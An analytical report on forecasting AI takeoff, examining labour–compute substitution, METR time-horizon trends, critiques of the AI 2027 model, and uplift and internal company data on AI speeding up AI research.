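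Data on today's productivity may not reveal the σ between tasks, just as steady growth may not reveal the σ between inputs. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* estimates how much more productive researchers are if they produce eight times as much code as before. If they used to spend half their time coding, they are now 2.7 times as productive if σ is 0.5 and 2.9 times as productive if σ is 2. With the lower σ, their code output per hour of coding must have risen 23-fold, because they moved time to other work. With the higher σ, it rose only about fivefold, because they spent more time coding. But if coding became instantaneous, productivity could never exceed four times its original level with the lower σ, while it would have no limit with the higher σ.

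### Small for timelines, large for takeoff

Under Cobb–Douglas, unlimited compute with a fixed staff would give unlimited progress. The AI Futures Model instead makes labour and compute slight complements because, Kwa recalls, Lifland thought such unlimited progress implausible. Kwa finds it less implausible than Lifland did and uses Cobb–Douglas. He also argues that the choice hardly affects the dates he predicts. In his simulations the ratio of labour to compute changes by a factor of only 10 to 100, and when 99% automation arrives around 2034 the ratio barely changes, because compute keeps growing too.

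The first table supports him for the two values in dispute. If labour grows 10 times as much as compute, effort is only 9% lower with σ at 0.87 than with σ at 1. If labour grows 100 times as much, effort is about a third lower, which fits his remark that the fastest simulations are the most affected. A σ of 0.5 would affect these simulations much more, because effort at 100 times would be 80% lower than with σ at 1.

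This does not hold for takeoff, and Kwa doesn't claim that it does. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, labour and compute start with equal weights, λ is 1 and β is 0.4. AI labour then grows in proportion to software efficiency, S, while experiment compute stays the same. These exponents give an r of 2.5, which is higher than most estimates, but with an r below 2 growth would not accelerate even under Cobb–Douglas. The table shows the growth rate of S as a multiple of its initial growth rate.

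| S relative to the start | σ = 1 | σ = 0.87 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| 100,000 | 3.2 | 0.34 | 0.02 |

With σ at 1, progress keeps accelerating. With σ at 0.87, progress speeds up by only 14%, peaks when software is about 15 times as efficient, and then slows down. The difference between these two values barely changes the date of automation, but it determines whether an explosion follows.

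Davidson is less worried about small departures from Cobb–Douglas, and thinks a σ between 0.83 and 1 makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But in his own formula, a 1,000-fold increase in labour raises effort 32-fold with σ at 1 and 10-fold with σ at 0.83, and whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly effort is still rising. He does allow for a bottleneck in his forecast of a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

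### Experiments on research itself

An experiment could vary compute separately from labour. The two are linked in the historical record, which is why it is so uninformative. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning compute budgets to show how much a researcher gains from extra compute. They also want to know how well algorithms found in small training runs carry over to large ones, which would help in choosing between Whitfill and Wu's two versions. But confirming a result at frontier scale requires a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford.

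Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute. Because this would be expensive, they suggest using AI labour in place of human labour, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

σ would be hard to measure with the survey. With equal weights and λ at 1, doubling the number of researchers would raise progress by 41% if σ is 1, by 40% if it is 0.87 and by 33% if it is 0.5. Few managers could tell these apart. Asking about a hundredfold increase would distinguish the values clearly, but managers have never experienced one. That is a reason to prefer experiments with AI labour, where a hundredfold increase may be affordable.

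Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials, but apparently nobody has yet published one that varies both inputs across research teams. Several studies from 2026 do record how AI research agents perform with different amounts of compute. The closest to an experiment is *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex eight research topics that need graphics chips and ran each three times on much faster chips than before. The average score from an automated reviewer fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. The paper concludes that the limit was the agent's ability to design experiments, not compute. We would expect this result if good research labour was the scarce input, but the study also found that automated reviewers overrate papers written by agents, so the score may miss real improvements.

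In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten agents each had up to 1,000 hours of chip time to train a model. Agents that used more time did not tend to produce models that people liked better (the correlation was −0.21), and one that used 19 hours beat two that used about 1,000. The agents differed in ability and chose how much time to use, so these results are of little help in estimating what any one of them would have gained from a larger budget.

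*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) removes the differences in ability by comparing repeated runs of the same agent with the same underlying model. Runs that used more of their compute budget scored higher, with a correlation of 0.55 over 312 runs. But an agent may continue because its search is going well, in which case success causes the higher compute use. Erdil and colleagues had the same problem with Stockfish.

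An experimenter could solve this problem by assigning the budgets. *RSIGym* (2026) provides a test environment in which the experimenter can change an agent's total budget while keeping the rest of the experiment the same. Setting only the total isn't enough to estimate σ, because the agent decides how to divide it. The experimenter would have to set labour and compute separately, for example by giving 1, 10 or 100 agents either 1, 10 or 100 units of experiment compute. With equal weights on labour and compute, σ would be about 1 if 100 agents with one unit of compute achieved ten times the research effort of a single agent with one unit, and about 0.5 if they achieved only twice as much. The experimenter would also need to estimate λ from the cases where both inputs rise together, to distinguish duplicated work from a shortage of compute.

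## Do capability trends show whether progress will speed up?

The returns to research and the elasticity σ describe possible causes of an acceleration, but a modeller can also look for the acceleration itself in measurements of AI capabilities. If each gain in capability makes the next one come sooner, a plot of capability against time should bend upwards. Forecasters have looked for this bend mainly in METR's time horizons, which the AI Futures Model also uses to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need.

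### From test results to a time horizon

METR gives AI systems a set of software and research tasks, and measures or estimates how long each would take a skilled person. For each system it then fits a curve to the success rates:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

P is a model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope s determines how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/s), which can be much shorter than h. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of 12 hours and an 80% time horizon of little more than one hour.

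A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks would take a person, not how long the system works alone, and the system usually finishes much sooner. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. The level of the series therefore depends on the choice of tasks, but its growth rate may not, and forecasters mainly extrapolate the growth rate.

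Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with Thomas Kwa and other METR researchers, introduced the measure in March 2025. They found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that this growth might have sped up in 2024.

### Three doubling times from one series

In January 2026, METR (2026) released new estimates called Time Horizon 1.1. They are based on 228 tasks, up from 170, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. The table gives the doubling times in days, with confidence intervals where METR published them.

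| Period of the fit | Old tasks | New tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17-fold |

The doubling time gets shorter as the starting date gets later, as one would expect if progress were accelerating, but part of this pattern comes from the change of tasks. With the old tasks, the interval for the doubling time since 2023 included the long-run figure of 196 days, so the growth rate might not have changed. The interval from the new tasks excludes that figure. Switching to the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and calls the new set an improvement overall.

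The estimated growth rate also depends on the starting date. GPT-4o came out fourteen months after GPT-4, yet METR measured its horizon at 5 or 6 minutes, compared with 3.5 for GPT-4. A fit that begins in 2024 therefore starts after a slow period and would look steep even if horizons had only returned to their long-run trend. METR gives no confidence interval for the 89-day figure. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the measurements show a trend over several years but are too noisy to show one over shorter periods. For example, the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out fifteen months later and was clearly more capable.

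In March 2026, METR corrected its curve fitting by removing a penalty term that had made all the curves too flat. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. The correction hardly affects the trend. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, and at 89 days per doubling, horizons double about eight times in two years. If the correction lowered only the last point by 20%, the doubling time would rise from 89 to about 92 days.

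Other choices have larger effects. The note in which METR (2026) explains the correction also tries different ways of analysing the same results for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As published | 12 hours |
| Every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7.2 hours |
| Rough correction for errors in task lengths | About 8 hours, possibly 5 to 12 |

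The second row shows that a system can do better on the test but get a shorter horizon. The fitted curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks. A few such failures flatten the curve, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length.

The main problem at the top of the range is a shortage of long tasks. None takes longer than 30 hours, and people have completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, so METR had to estimate the length of the rest. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described the expanded set as "nearly saturated". By May, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

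METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that systematic errors in the lengths of long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months apart, with published horizons of 60 and 320 minutes, which is 2.4 doublings, or one every 113 days. If errors in task lengths doubled the later figure, there were only 1.4 doublings, or one every 193 days, and the acceleration disappears. An error of that size is quite possible, since METR finds that about a fifth of its estimated task lengths are wrong by more than a factor of four.

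METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days. That is between METR's January figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024, so it is not evidence that doubling times got shorter during 2026. However, the tasks have changed again, so comparing the figures directly is unsafe.

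### What a 10% change does

To see how much the shape of the curve matters, suppose that a time horizon starts at one hour and takes four months to double. Each later doubling might take the same time as the one before, 10% less, or 10% more. If D is the length of the first doubling and q is the fraction by which each one shortens, then n doublings take

D · (1 − (1 − q)^n) / q

The table gives the results in months. The last column uses the same formula with q at −0.1.

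| Doublings | Horizon reached | Same time each | 10% less each | 10% more each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 hours | 12 | 10.8 | 13.2 |
| 5 | 32 hours | 20 | 16.4 | 24.4 |
| 10 | About six working months | 40 | 26 | 64 |
| 20 | About 500 working years | 80 | 35 | 229 |
| Without limit | Infinite | Never | 40 | Never |

As in Eth and Davidson's toy model, infinitely many ever-shorter doublings fit into a finite time, which here is D/q, or 40 months. Forecasters use "superexponential" for any curve that grows faster than an exponential, although most such curves never become infinite.

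After three doublings, the average doubling has taken 3.6 months on the shrinking path and 4.4 months on the lengthening one. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023, 107 to 161 days (3.5 to 5.3 months), includes both averages. After ten doublings, the averages are 2.6 and 6.4 months, and the interval excludes both. A seemingly modest uncertainty in a published doubling time can therefore be consistent with very different futures.

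In practice the paths are even harder to tell apart, because nobody knows exactly how long the first doubling took. Suppose it took 4.4 months and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The horizon would still double three times in twelve months, and during that year the curve would never differ by more than 9% from one with a steady four-month doubling. That difference is small compared with METR's intervals for individual systems, which have typically extended a factor of two in each direction. Yet the accelerating curve becomes infinite in month 44, when the steady one has completed eleven doublings.

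If the first doubling takes exactly four months, the shrinking and steady paths differ by a factor of two after about 17 months, with horizons of 38 and 19 hours. Both exceed the 16-hour limit of the January tasks, so the measurement would fail just as it was about to become informative. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Daniel Kokotajlo worried that because longer tasks cost more to write and time, METR would give up by 2027, leaving nobody able to tell a steady exponential from a curve heading for infinity. The November update eases this concern for now.

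A longer record should help, because errors in measuring individual systems average out. The horizon has doubled roughly 13 times since GPT-2. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the one before, doublings would now take about a quarter as long as they did at the start. METR's three fits are compatible with this gradual shortening, but also with one steady rate until about 2024 and a faster steady rate since.

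### Why some forecasters expect the curve to bend

The AI Futures Project's main argument for a superexponential is conceptual. The group expects AI eventually to outperform people on tasks of every length, which on one reading of the measure would give it an unbounded time horizon. An exponential never becomes infinite, so if AI reaches that point, the horizon must at some stage grow faster than exponentially. The group also suggests that long tasks have more in common with one another than short ones do, so going from one-month to two-month projects may require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day projects.

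This argument depends on how very long tasks are scored. METR measures the share of tasks a system completes, not whether it does better than a person. An AI could beat every human at tasks of every length and still fail more often as tasks got longer, in which case its 50% horizon would be finite. *AI 2027* acknowledged this when it was published.

Even if the horizon does become infinite one day, the argument doesn't determine when. In the example above, it happens after 40 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, but after 400 months if each takes 1% less. The two paths differ by only about one month over the first three doublings.

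In the AI Futures Model, the doubling difficulty growth factor sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. The model applies this factor to growth in effective compute, so the horizon can accelerate even without help from AI. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that Kokotajlo's settings gave a median of 2029 for the Automated Coder with an accelerating curve and 2034 with an exponential one. If he also assumed that horizons would keep doubling about every four months, as they seemed to have done recently, the exponential curve gave 2030. That is only one year later than with the accelerating curve, so the shape would hardly matter, but only if one trusts the faster recent rate.

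Kwa tried a wider range of values in the METR note that introduces his simpler model. He reports that this parameter alone could move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He considers time horizon "too poorly defined" to determine the parameter, and thinks rough estimates of more direct measures, such as uplift, would narrow the range much more.

His objection goes beyond a shortage of data. All of METR's tasks are self-contained, while most human projects that last for months involve other people. METR asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI can replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job independently. None of the tasks involves repeated exchanges with a person, so there is no right answer. Two teams could write equally sensible sets of three-year tasks, one much harder for AI than the other, and find different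 growth factors for the same systems. In that case the parameter depends partly on how the horizon is measured, and more data on the present tasks wouldn't determine it.

Kokotajlo calls the METR trend the best single source of evidence available, but says he is nervous about relying on it so much.

### The curves in *AI 2027*

The model behind *AI 2027* is an example of forecasting when the data don't determine the shape of the trend. One of its two methods started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, with a doubling time of about 4.5 months. It gave roughly equal weight to exponential growth and to a superexponential curve in which each doubling took 10% less time than the last. It then added the effect of AI speeding up research, so even the curve labelled exponential bent upwards.

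In June 2025, a computational physicist writing under a pseudonym published a detailed critique. One objection was that the superexponential curve reaches infinity after D/q, or 45 months, regardless of where it starts and how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. A reader had tested this by starting the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, about 36 doublings further back. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, that would delay the result by more than 13 years. The most likely arrival date was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The 10% figure for q also originally had no uncertainty range.

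The physicist also ran the model backwards to compare it with the past. The authors had assumed that AI already made research about 1.1 times as fast. Their equation, extended back to 2022, implied that AI assistance had sped up research by about two-thirds since then, but one of the forecasters had estimated the effect at 3% to 30%. With the model's speed-up included, the median superexponential curve did not match METR's past measurements. A widely shared graph seemed to match them better, but the authors had drawn it as a rough illustration of the forecast, not generated it with the model.

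To show how little the data could determine, the physicist fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable constants, to METR's 11 measurements. The curves fitted almost equally well, but one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other gave a horizon of a few months. This is another case of equifinality of structure, and because both curves accelerate, it shows that agreeing growth is superexponential doesn't settle when a given time horizon will be reached.

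The second method, which the authors preferred, began by forecasting when AI would reach expert level on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. They fitted an S-shaped curve and chose its ceiling by judgement. When the physicist estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the fit suggested that AI had already almost reached its maximum score. The early part of an S-curve gives little information about where it will level off. In the simulations, each forecaster entered his own date rather than taking one directly from the fitted curve.

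Eli Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, agreed that the graph was unrepresentative. They paid the physicist $500 for finding this and other mistakes. They also withdrew an argument that shorter delays between training and releasing AI systems were evidence of acceleration. The physicist had shown that shorter delays were more likely to be evidence against it, because earlier release makes progress look faster than it is.

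They defended the rest, arguing that an S-curve made no sense if its ceiling was below scores people had already achieved. They thought it better to estimate an important factor by judgement than to leave it out for lack of data, and they found the physicist's slower curve less plausible than their own. They also argued that the case for acceleration gets stronger at long horizons, because going from 100 years to 1,000 seems much easier than going from one day to ten.

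Lifland had already revised the model when the critique appeared. The new version included uncertainty about the 10% and allowed acceleration to begin only after the horizon reached a longer length. Its two methods gave medians of 2029 and 2030 for a superhuman coder.

The forecasters are right that using a plain exponential is also a judgement, because it sets the growth factor to a particular value. But this doesn't answer the physicist's main point. Historical data did not determine the choice of curve, so the forecast date came largely from the forecasters' view of how AI improves at long tasks.

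### Four explanations for a steeper line

If progress really has been faster since 2024, its future course depends on the cause. A change in the test would have no effect on future progress. If companies increased compute more quickly, the faster pace would last only as long as they could keep doing so. A new training method might give a temporary boost, while help from AI could grow as AI improves.

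METR can check the effect of new tasks by testing older systems on them. For its January comparison, it retested 14 of the 33 systems it had measured before. Some older systems are no longer available, and METR didn't retest any from before 2023, so the longest comparison still combines results from different tests.

Kokotajlo's preferred explanation for the faster growth since 2024 is reinforcement learning. Companies initially used little compute for it and could increase that amount very quickly. If reinforcement learning started at 1% of training compute and its share grew tenfold a year, it would reach 100% after two years and could then grow only as fast as total training compute. *METR Time Horizons* also predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of compute spending.

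Kokotajlo favours this explanation over an inherent superexponential because other benchmarks sped up at the same time, even though nobody expects their scores to rise towards infinity. The ECI supports this reading, since the best score appears to have changed pace once and then risen in a fairly straight line. Epoch AI found that it had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, almost twice the previous pace. Its later estimate, with data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024.

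A straight ECI line doesn't rule out accelerating time horizons, because the two scales measure different things. If the ECI rises 15 points a year and the time horizon doubles every four months, each doubling corresponds to five ECI points. If longer tasks become easier to master, a doubling might later take only four points. The horizon would then accelerate even if the ECI kept rising in a straight line and the underlying research didn't speed up.

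The most direct evidence on AI assistance comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), whose researchers had access to internal data on training compute and unreleased systems. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that the scores of Anthropic's systems on the company's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that they tentatively attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If so, the other causes alone would have raised the pace to only about 1.2 times its former level.

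That interval understates the uncertainty about the size of the acceleration. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 when METR includes other companies' systems. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary growth afterwards look like a speed-up. Outsiders can't fully check whether the acceleration is due to AI, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

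The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released systems could see a simpler pattern, with a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. Including unreleased systems makes that account harder to maintain. But even if the pace has doubled, the result is only a faster exponential if the new pace stays constant. For the horizon to follow a curve towards infinity, the pace has to keep rising, and a year of data since October 2025 is too short to show whether it will.

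Progress on the tested tasks also may not carry over to the rest of research. Newsroom America reports that, in METR's November update, AI systems designed new evaluations and METR staff judged none of them useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that the length of task AI could handle at 80% success in OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. A few months of data from one company can't establish a long-run rate, but they suggest that a modeller who fits an accelerating curve to easily checked tasks could overestimate how quickly AI will take over research.

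## What can history say about AI that does AI research?

Until recently, AI contributed so little to AI research that there is almost no record to extrapolate from. A takeoff model may have several parameters for how AI replaces researchers, and all of them could take very different values without noticeably changing the model's simulation of the past.

In his note for METR, Thomas Kwa writes that he would ideally backtest his eight-parameter model by starting it in an earlier year and comparing its output with what happened next. He thinks this is probably not feasible because automation, the main effect he is modelling, was minimal before 2025. A backtest on earlier years would mostly check his assumptions about compute and staff, and a model without automation would do about as well.

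### One anchor and an unknown slope

Kwa's automation schedule is an S-shaped logistic curve. Two numbers determine it, the share of research tasks AI can do today, which anchors the curve, and the slope v. Kwa expresses the slope as 1/v and gives a range of 1.5 to 4.2. Effective compute has to rise by a factor of e^(1/v) to take AI from half of the tasks to 73% of them, so his range implies a factor between 4.5 and 67. A colleague, David Rein, prefers a range of 2.1 to 4.2 for 1/v.

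The anchor is Kwa's assumption that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026. At the midpoint, 37.5%, AI could do 0.6 tasks for every one it could not. At 99% automation it can do 99 for every one it cannot, a ratio 165 times as high. On a logistic curve this ratio grows in proportion to effective compute raised to the power v, so effective compute has to grow by a factor of 165^(1/v). In Kwa's model, software efficiency grows 5-fold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. The table assumes that effective compute has grown at that rate since 2024 and will continue to, with no speed-up from AI.

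| | Fast slope (1/v = 1.5) | Slow slope (1/v = 4.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could do, January 2024 | 2% | 15% |
| Tasks AI could do, January 2025 | 10% | 25% |
| Tasks AI could do, January 2026 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Further growth in effective compute needed for 99% | About 2,100 times | About 2 billion times |
| Time needed | 3 years | 8.4 years |

The anchor matters much less than the slope. Raising the anchor from 25% to 50% brings 99% automation forward by about eight months on the fast slope and 22 months on the slow one. In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, changes to the slope and the difficulty exponent β also delay automation the most. In his full simulations, the median date moves into 2036 only when 1/v exceeds 3.6.

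The two slopes imply nearly the same past progress. In Kwa's model, automation affects software progress only by multiplying research labour, which has a small exponent, about 0.21 in the middle of his ranges. In January 2025, AI would have made software progress 2% faster on the fast slope and 6% faster on the slow one. If efficiency grew 5-fold a year on the fast slope, it would have grown 5.3-fold on the slow one. Published estimates of that growth run from under 3-fold to 10-fold, so the difference is too small to detect.

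Measurements of the share of research tasks AI could do would be more informative, but no one has made them. The slow slope implies that AI could already do a quarter of research tasks at the start of 2025. That is hard to reconcile with Kwa's remark that automation was minimal until then, which he gave as his reason for not backtesting the model. The remark is therefore some evidence against the slow end of his range.

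The top of the curve is even harder to infer from the past. Kwa chose a logistic because it is the simplest curve between 0 and 1, and because it seems natural that each gain in capability should automate a constant fraction of the remaining work. His curve never reaches 100%. The AI Futures Model uses a logistic that levels off at 105% by default, so that AI eventually automates all coding. Kwa calls that number "somewhat arbitrary". Raising the ceiling of his curve to 105%, with the same anchor, changes the share for January 2025 by less than half a percentage point on either slope, but it cuts the time to 99% from 3 years to 2 on the fast slope and from 8.4 years to 5.6 on the slow one.

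### What uplift can calibrate

In Kwa's model, uplift is 1/(1−f), where f is the share of tasks AI can do, so uplift minus one is the ratio of tasks AI can do to tasks it cannot. One uplift study therefore gives the model's anchor, and two comparable studies at different dates give its slope. When effective compute grows steadily, uplift minus one grows exponentially, as Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project also assumes for coding. It doubles every 4.9 months on Kwa's fast slope and every 13.6 months on his slow one.

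The strongest design is a randomised trial, which METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do on their own projects, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each one. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI reduced productivity. If we read this as an uplift of at most 1.05 in early 2025, and accept Kwa's middle value of 1.6 for a year later, 1/v is about 1, which is steeper than anything in his range. On the slow slope, uplift should already have been 1.33 in early 2025.

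But these developers knew their code unusually well and were asked to contribute work that would take no more than two hours, so their results may not carry over to AI research. METR ran a larger study with 57 developers in late 2025, but Tadepalli leaves it out of his calibration because METR itself said that developers were selective about which tasks they submitted and that their time reports were unreliable.

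More recent figures come mainly from surveys. In METR's survey of technical workers, published in May 2026, respondents reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff reported gains of about 4 times when the company surveyed them for its Claude Mythos Preview model. Combining these figures with the 2025 trial in one series would give a very steep slope, but much of that could come from differences in who took part and how researchers asked.

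Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts Anthropic's fourfold productivity figure and also disputes what such a figure would mean for the pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace would take an uplift about ten times larger than it observed, or around 40. The post's guess is that speeding up labour 5-fold would be enough. If the pace rises as a power of uplift, an uplift of 4 makes progress 30% faster on Anthropic's estimate and about 80% faster on the post's. Even a perfect measurement of uplift wouldn't settle how much it speeds up progress, because that depends on how heavily research relies on compute as well as labour.

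### What AI companies measure about themselves

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so better evidence has to come from inside the companies. The table lists this internal evidence alongside the uplift studies. Cunningham and colleagues collected most of the figures, and Chan and colleagues reported the two long-running Anthropic series.

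| Who measured | What they measured | Result | What it can calibrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Speed of developers with and without AI, by random assignment | AI slowed them down, early 2025 | Anchor for early 2025 |
| METR | Technical workers' own estimates of uplift | 1.4 to 2, early 2026 | Anchor, if self-reports are accurate |
| Anthropic | Staff's own estimates of uplift | About 4, spring 2026 | Anchor for one company |
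| Anthropic | Share of approved code written by AI | Low single digits in January 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Very little alone |
| Anthropic | Share of research work AI completes under high-level supervision | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August | Slope |
| Anthropic | How often AI makes better research decisions than people | 50% for 2025 models, 64% in April 2026 | Growth of research taste |
| OpenAI | Share of research compute used for internal coding by AI | Rose 100-fold in six months to July 2026 | Growth of AI labour |
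| METR | Gains from spending more on agents that speed up training of a small model | Level off at a few thousand dollars per run | Returns to extra AI labour |

The share of code written by AI is the least useful measure for a takeoff model, although it has the longest record. An 80% share, if used as f, would imply an uplift of 5. Redwood Research has guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with little value. Writing code is also only one stage of the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint at Anthropic once AI was writing so much of the code.

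METR's experiment with agents is a rare direct test of how progress responds to more AI labour. The agents found cheap ways to speed up training at first, but further spending soon produced almost no improvement, while human contributors kept finding improvements at roughly $2,500 of labour per 1%. This is evidence of sharply diminishing returns to searching with a given generation of AI. It doesn't show how much the next generation would add, because the result is about spending more on agents, not using better ones.

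Anthropic's index of research work comes closest to measuring f directly over time. According to Tadepalli, the company sorts its model research into 378 task categories, weights each by the staff time spent on it, and rates how far AI has automated it. The next table converts the index and the uplift figures into Kwa's slope, again assuming that effective compute grows 13-fold a year.

| Basis | Doubling time of uplift minus one | Implied 1/v | Time from 37.5% to 99% |
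|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa's slow slope | 13.6 months | 4.2 | 8.4 years |
| Kwa's fast slope | 4.9 months | 1.5 | 3.0 years |
| Kokotajlo's judgement for coding | 5 months | 1.5 | 3.1 years |
| Anthropic staff surveys, adjusted for an unusually good model | 3.5 months | 1.1 | 2.1 years |
| Anthropic staff surveys, unadjusted | 2 months | 0.6 | 1.2 years |
| Anthropic's index of research work | 1 month | 0.3 | 7 months |

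Evidence from inside Anthropic implies a faster slope than any value Kwa considered, but the last row is not a credible forecast. The index counts work that AI completes with only high-level supervision. If AI gradually takes over 80% of a job and staff then start to trust it with the rest, the index can jump even though capability has changed little. Staff may also have started delegating some work months after AI became able to do it. The level of the index is less striking than its slope, since 26% in August is near the bottom of the range Kwa gave for January.

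Anthropic publishes only totals, not the task list or each task's rating, so outsiders can't check whether the mix of work stayed the same. Kwa suggests having older AI systems attempt the tasks that people now give to newer ones, which would avoid some of these problems. Because the tasks would be the same, the difference in success rates would come from capability rather than from changes in what people ask AI to do.

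### Fifteen percent per point

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already helps research enough for progress to accelerate with compute and staff held fixed. Their method doesn't require an automation schedule. They follow a small improvement in software efficiency around the feedback loop, using elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of three elasticities exceeds one:

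(returns to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of software efficiency on capability) > 1

They measure capability with the ECI. The second term is then the proportional rise in research effort per additional ECI point, and the third is the number of ECI points gained when the natural logarithm of S rises by one.

They assume that software efficiency and research effort have each grown about 3-fold a year, so the returns to research, r, are 1. They use 6.5, the slope of the ECI against the logarithm of training compute, as the effect of efficiency on capability. This assumes that better algorithms and more compute raise capability in the same way. The product then exceeds one if each ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

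A doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. If each point raises research effort by 15%, effort roughly doubles, which is what the next doubling of efficiency requires when r is 1. Below 15% per point, each doubling of efficiency raises effort by less than the next doubling requires, so 15% is the threshold.

They have almost no evidence on the remaining term, so they make a rough estimate from uplift. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher. If uplift rose from 1 to Anthropic's reported 4 over those 16 points, it grew by about 9% per point. By this estimate, the feedback loop has a little over half the strength it needs. Uplift would have had to reach nearly 12 over the same 16 points to meet the condition.

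*Fitting AI takeoff models to historical data* considers the 4-fold figure very likely too high. It adds that research effort rises by less than the uplift in human tasks, since labour is only part of what research requires. Both points put the true value below 9%. A second method also suggests a lower value, though the paper lacks the data to finish the calculation. If companies divide their research budgets efficiently, the effect of one ECI point is the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by how much a point of capability is worth in extra copies. Existing estimates put the worth of a point at 0.15 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, AI labour would need to take up about half of all research spending to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 no share would be large enough.

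However, 9% is an average over a period in which the effect was probably rising. According to the paper, moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If capabilities grew at the usual 15 ECI points a year, the rise in the Anthropic staff surveys from 1.25 to 4 in seven months would come to about 13% per point, close to the threshold. Anthropic's capabilities rose faster than usual in those months, so the true figure is probably lower. By the paper's estimates, self-sustaining acceleration has not begun, but its model doesn't rule it out in the near future.

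The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues list published rates of algorithmic progress from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year, and the result depends heavily on which one a modeller uses:

| Growth of software efficiency | Returns to research, r | Rise in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold a year | 0.37 | 42% |
| 3-fold a year | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold a year | 1.1 | 13% |
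| 10-fold a year | 2.1 | 7% |

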